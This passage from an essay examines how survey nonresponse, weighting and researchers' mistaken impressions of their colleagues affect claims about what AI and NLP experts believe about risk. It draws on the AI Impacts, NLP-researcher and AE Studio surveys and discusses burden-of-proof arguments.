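Researchers know at least something about the people who don't reply. In a separate 2024 poll by the Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of American registered voters identified as Republicans or Democrats, in almost equal numbers. Dominitz and Manski therefore think it may be reasonable to assume that between 30 and 70 percent of the non-respondents in the *New York Times* poll preferred Trump. That assumption alone reduces the margin from 49.3 to 19.7 points.

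They also try assuming that supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer, so that support for Trump was up to 10 points lower among non-respondents. The best estimate of his support is then 49.5 percent, with a margin of about 5 points. This is much more useful than the worst case, but Trump no longer appears to lead.

The same method shows what a critic of the AI Impacts survey has to believe. If non-respondents differ from respondents by at most 10 percentage points in either direction, between 30 and 47 percent of all the researchers give at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the difference can be as large as 20 points, the range is 21 to 55 percent, so the researchers who give that chance could be a minority or a majority.

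Suppose a critic says that fewer than one in ten researchers hold this view. If that were true, at most about 5 percent of the non-respondents could hold it, compared with 38 percent of the respondents. Worried researchers would then have been more than five times as likely to respond as the others. Paul Christiano thought even a threefold difference was implausible.

Researchers can at least partly test such assumptions. AI Impacts reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, which is evidence against the possibility that worried people recognised the organisers and were keener to help them. It also points out that the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 one and the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome. If worried volunteers were producing that median, a higher response rate should have lowered it. But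 the comparison is weak because opinions could have changed in seven years. A team could also compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders, since late respondents may resemble the people who never answer.

Weighting, the usual remedy for nonresponse, counts answers more heavily from groups that responded less often. It works if the people who answered in each group think like those who didn't. If industry researchers respond half as often as academics, weighting counts each of their answers twice. But if the industry researchers who answered were more worried than their colleagues, weighting also doubles the influence of that unrepresentative sample. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work by Horowitz and Manski showing that weighting can increase bias when nothing is known about non-respondents.

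A reader who accepted only conclusions that hold whatever the nonrespondents believe would have to throw out nearly every survey, including the ones critics rely on. At 26 percent, the median response rate AI Impacts cites for surveys in general, the share of the whole group that holds a view could fall anywhere in a range 74 points wide. But *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a survey is often the only way to study the attitudes of a large group whose beliefs are implicit.

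The worst case also requires the 85 percent of researchers who didn't answer the AI Impacts survey to all think alike while the other 15 percent are divided, which would be very odd. Election results suggest real errors are much smaller. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared thousands of American polls with the votes that followed and found a typical error of about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the published margins imply but far below the worst case of 49. Polls of AI researchers may have larger errors, because there are no election results to correct them against.

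### How well do researchers know their colleagues' opinions?

Without a survey, people usually judge a field by impressions from conversations, conferences and social media. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested such impressions in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They took the idea from Bourget and Chalmers, who had asked philosophers to guess the results of the 2009 survey and found that many guessed badly. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that a field's received wisdom reflects what most of its members believe the majority thinks.

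In May and June 2022, the NLP team asked researchers whether they agreed with each of about 30 controversial statements. Respondents then estimated what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. The target population was everyone who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, 6,323 people in all. Of these, 327 took part, or about 5 percent. These results include the largest errors and two accurate guesses:

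| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks (standard tests) | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
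| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse | 57% | 59% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

Researchers thought that nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, when only about one respondent in six did. They also thought opinion was evenly split on a view that four in five held. People who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only slightly confident were off by 18.5.

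So a claim about a field that rests on impression can easily be wrong by 20 or 30 percentage points, enough to make a small minority look like half the field, even when it comes from someone who works there. Thorstad isn't a biologist, and he probably can't judge biologists' opinions better than these researchers judged their own colleagues'. The same goes for anyone who says from experience that most AI researchers are worried about extinction, or that hardly any are.

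Some of the error may arise because people who have no idea often choose the middle band, which overstates support for rare views and understates it for common ones. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility and also suggest that social media may amplify a few loud voices. Either way, the impression that a field is divided is weak evidence that it is.

The figures for actual agreement may not represent the whole field. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, in mailing lists and with stickers at a conference. Of the respondents, 58 percent were from the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. If the respondents' views differed from those of the field as a whole, some guesses that look wrong may have been right about the field.

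On scaling, though, the average guess that 47 percent would agree with the statement would be right only if nearly half of the non-respondents agreed, almost three times the share among respondents. The result on other disciplines also looks solid, because 68 percent of respondents in industry and 85 percent of those in universities agreed, both well above the average guess of 53 percent.

A later survey shows how much this problem matters. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), AE Studio recruited about 125 AI alignment researchers and 250 people active in effective altruism, mostly through posts on two forums. Respondents gave their own opinions and then predicted their community's. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought their colleagues saw alignment and progress in AI capabilities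 as incompatible. But they accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising.

The effective altruists predicted that their community would find AI risk and existential risk the most promising causes, but they rated global health and animal welfare higher themselves. AE Studio concluded that the community had misjudged itself.

A commenter under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disagreed, citing larger surveys in which AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities among more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations. AE Studio replied that the surveys had asked different questions, since a person can call every cause promising but can't give every cause top priority. If the commenter is right, the participants had judged their movement fairly well, and AE Studio's sample misrepresented it.

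Not every such test finds large errors. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to predict their peers' median answer to a question about digital minds, meaning computers with subjective experience: ten years after the first one is created, what share of citizens will believe that such minds exist? Three groups of experts were off by 3.6, 4.3 and 6.5 points on average, and none of these errors was statistically significant. But the median answers were between 57.5 and 66 percent, so an uninformed guess near the middle of the scale would also have been fairly accurate.

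Even in a small field, people disagree about what the community believes. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* reports that many people the organisers talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. When two insiders have incompatible impressions, at least one of them is wrong.

### Does the burden of proof fall equally on both sides?

"Most experts share this concern" and "most experts reject it" are both claims about how many experts hold the concern, so they need the same kind of evidence. If nobody has measured that number, we shouldn't assume either claim is true. A critic who says only that a majority hasn't been shown needs no survey, because this undercuts the claim, in Pollock's sense, without asserting the opposite. But a critic who says that most experts reject the concern needs as much evidence as someone who says that most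 share it.

Some claims are more likely than others before any data is collected. Few people can have considered and accepted transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism together, so Cremer and Kemp could reasonably expect the combination to be rare. Such background knowledge is legitimate evidence, and it means that a modest survey could be enough to confirm their claim, but it doesn't justify presenting an expectation as a finding. It also helps them much less with the separate parts, such as a preference for a larger happy population, which turned out to be fairly common.

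Another objection is that a large foundation can afford to poll a profession and a critic with a blog usually can't, so requiring the same evidence from both may protect whoever has the money. This is a good reason for funders to pay for surveys of the fields they support and to let critics help write the questions, but it doesn't justify accepting a critic's guess about the result. A critic who can't afford a poll can still write "several experts" instead of "most experts".

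Wrong claims about what researchers in a field believe can do harm in two ways. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks her colleagues don't value it. If enough people do this, the view that the topic matters will look as rare in the literature as everyone assumed. Other researchers waste effort defending a position as provocative when most of their colleagues already accept it.

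In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists can avoid this choice by reporting how probable a claim is and leaving others to decide what to do.

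Suppose a funder is 70 percent sure that most experts consider a danger negligible, and will drop the subject if they do. If wrongly dropping it would do ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing, the funder should drop it only when more than about 91 percent sure. The high stakes raise the threshold for dropping the subject from 50 to about 91 percent, but they don't change how sure the funder is about what experts think. A critic who tells the funder that experts "mostly reject" the danger, without saying how sure he is, leaves out the number that the decision depends on.

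Each side can use the stakes to demand more evidence from the other. Supporters of existential risk research can say that wrongly dismissing a real danger might lead to billions of deaths. Cremer and Kemp can say that researchers hoping to shape everyone's future must not wrongly assume that everyone shares their values. Both arguments are reasons to be careful about acting on a guess about what people believe, but neither makes the guess more accurate.
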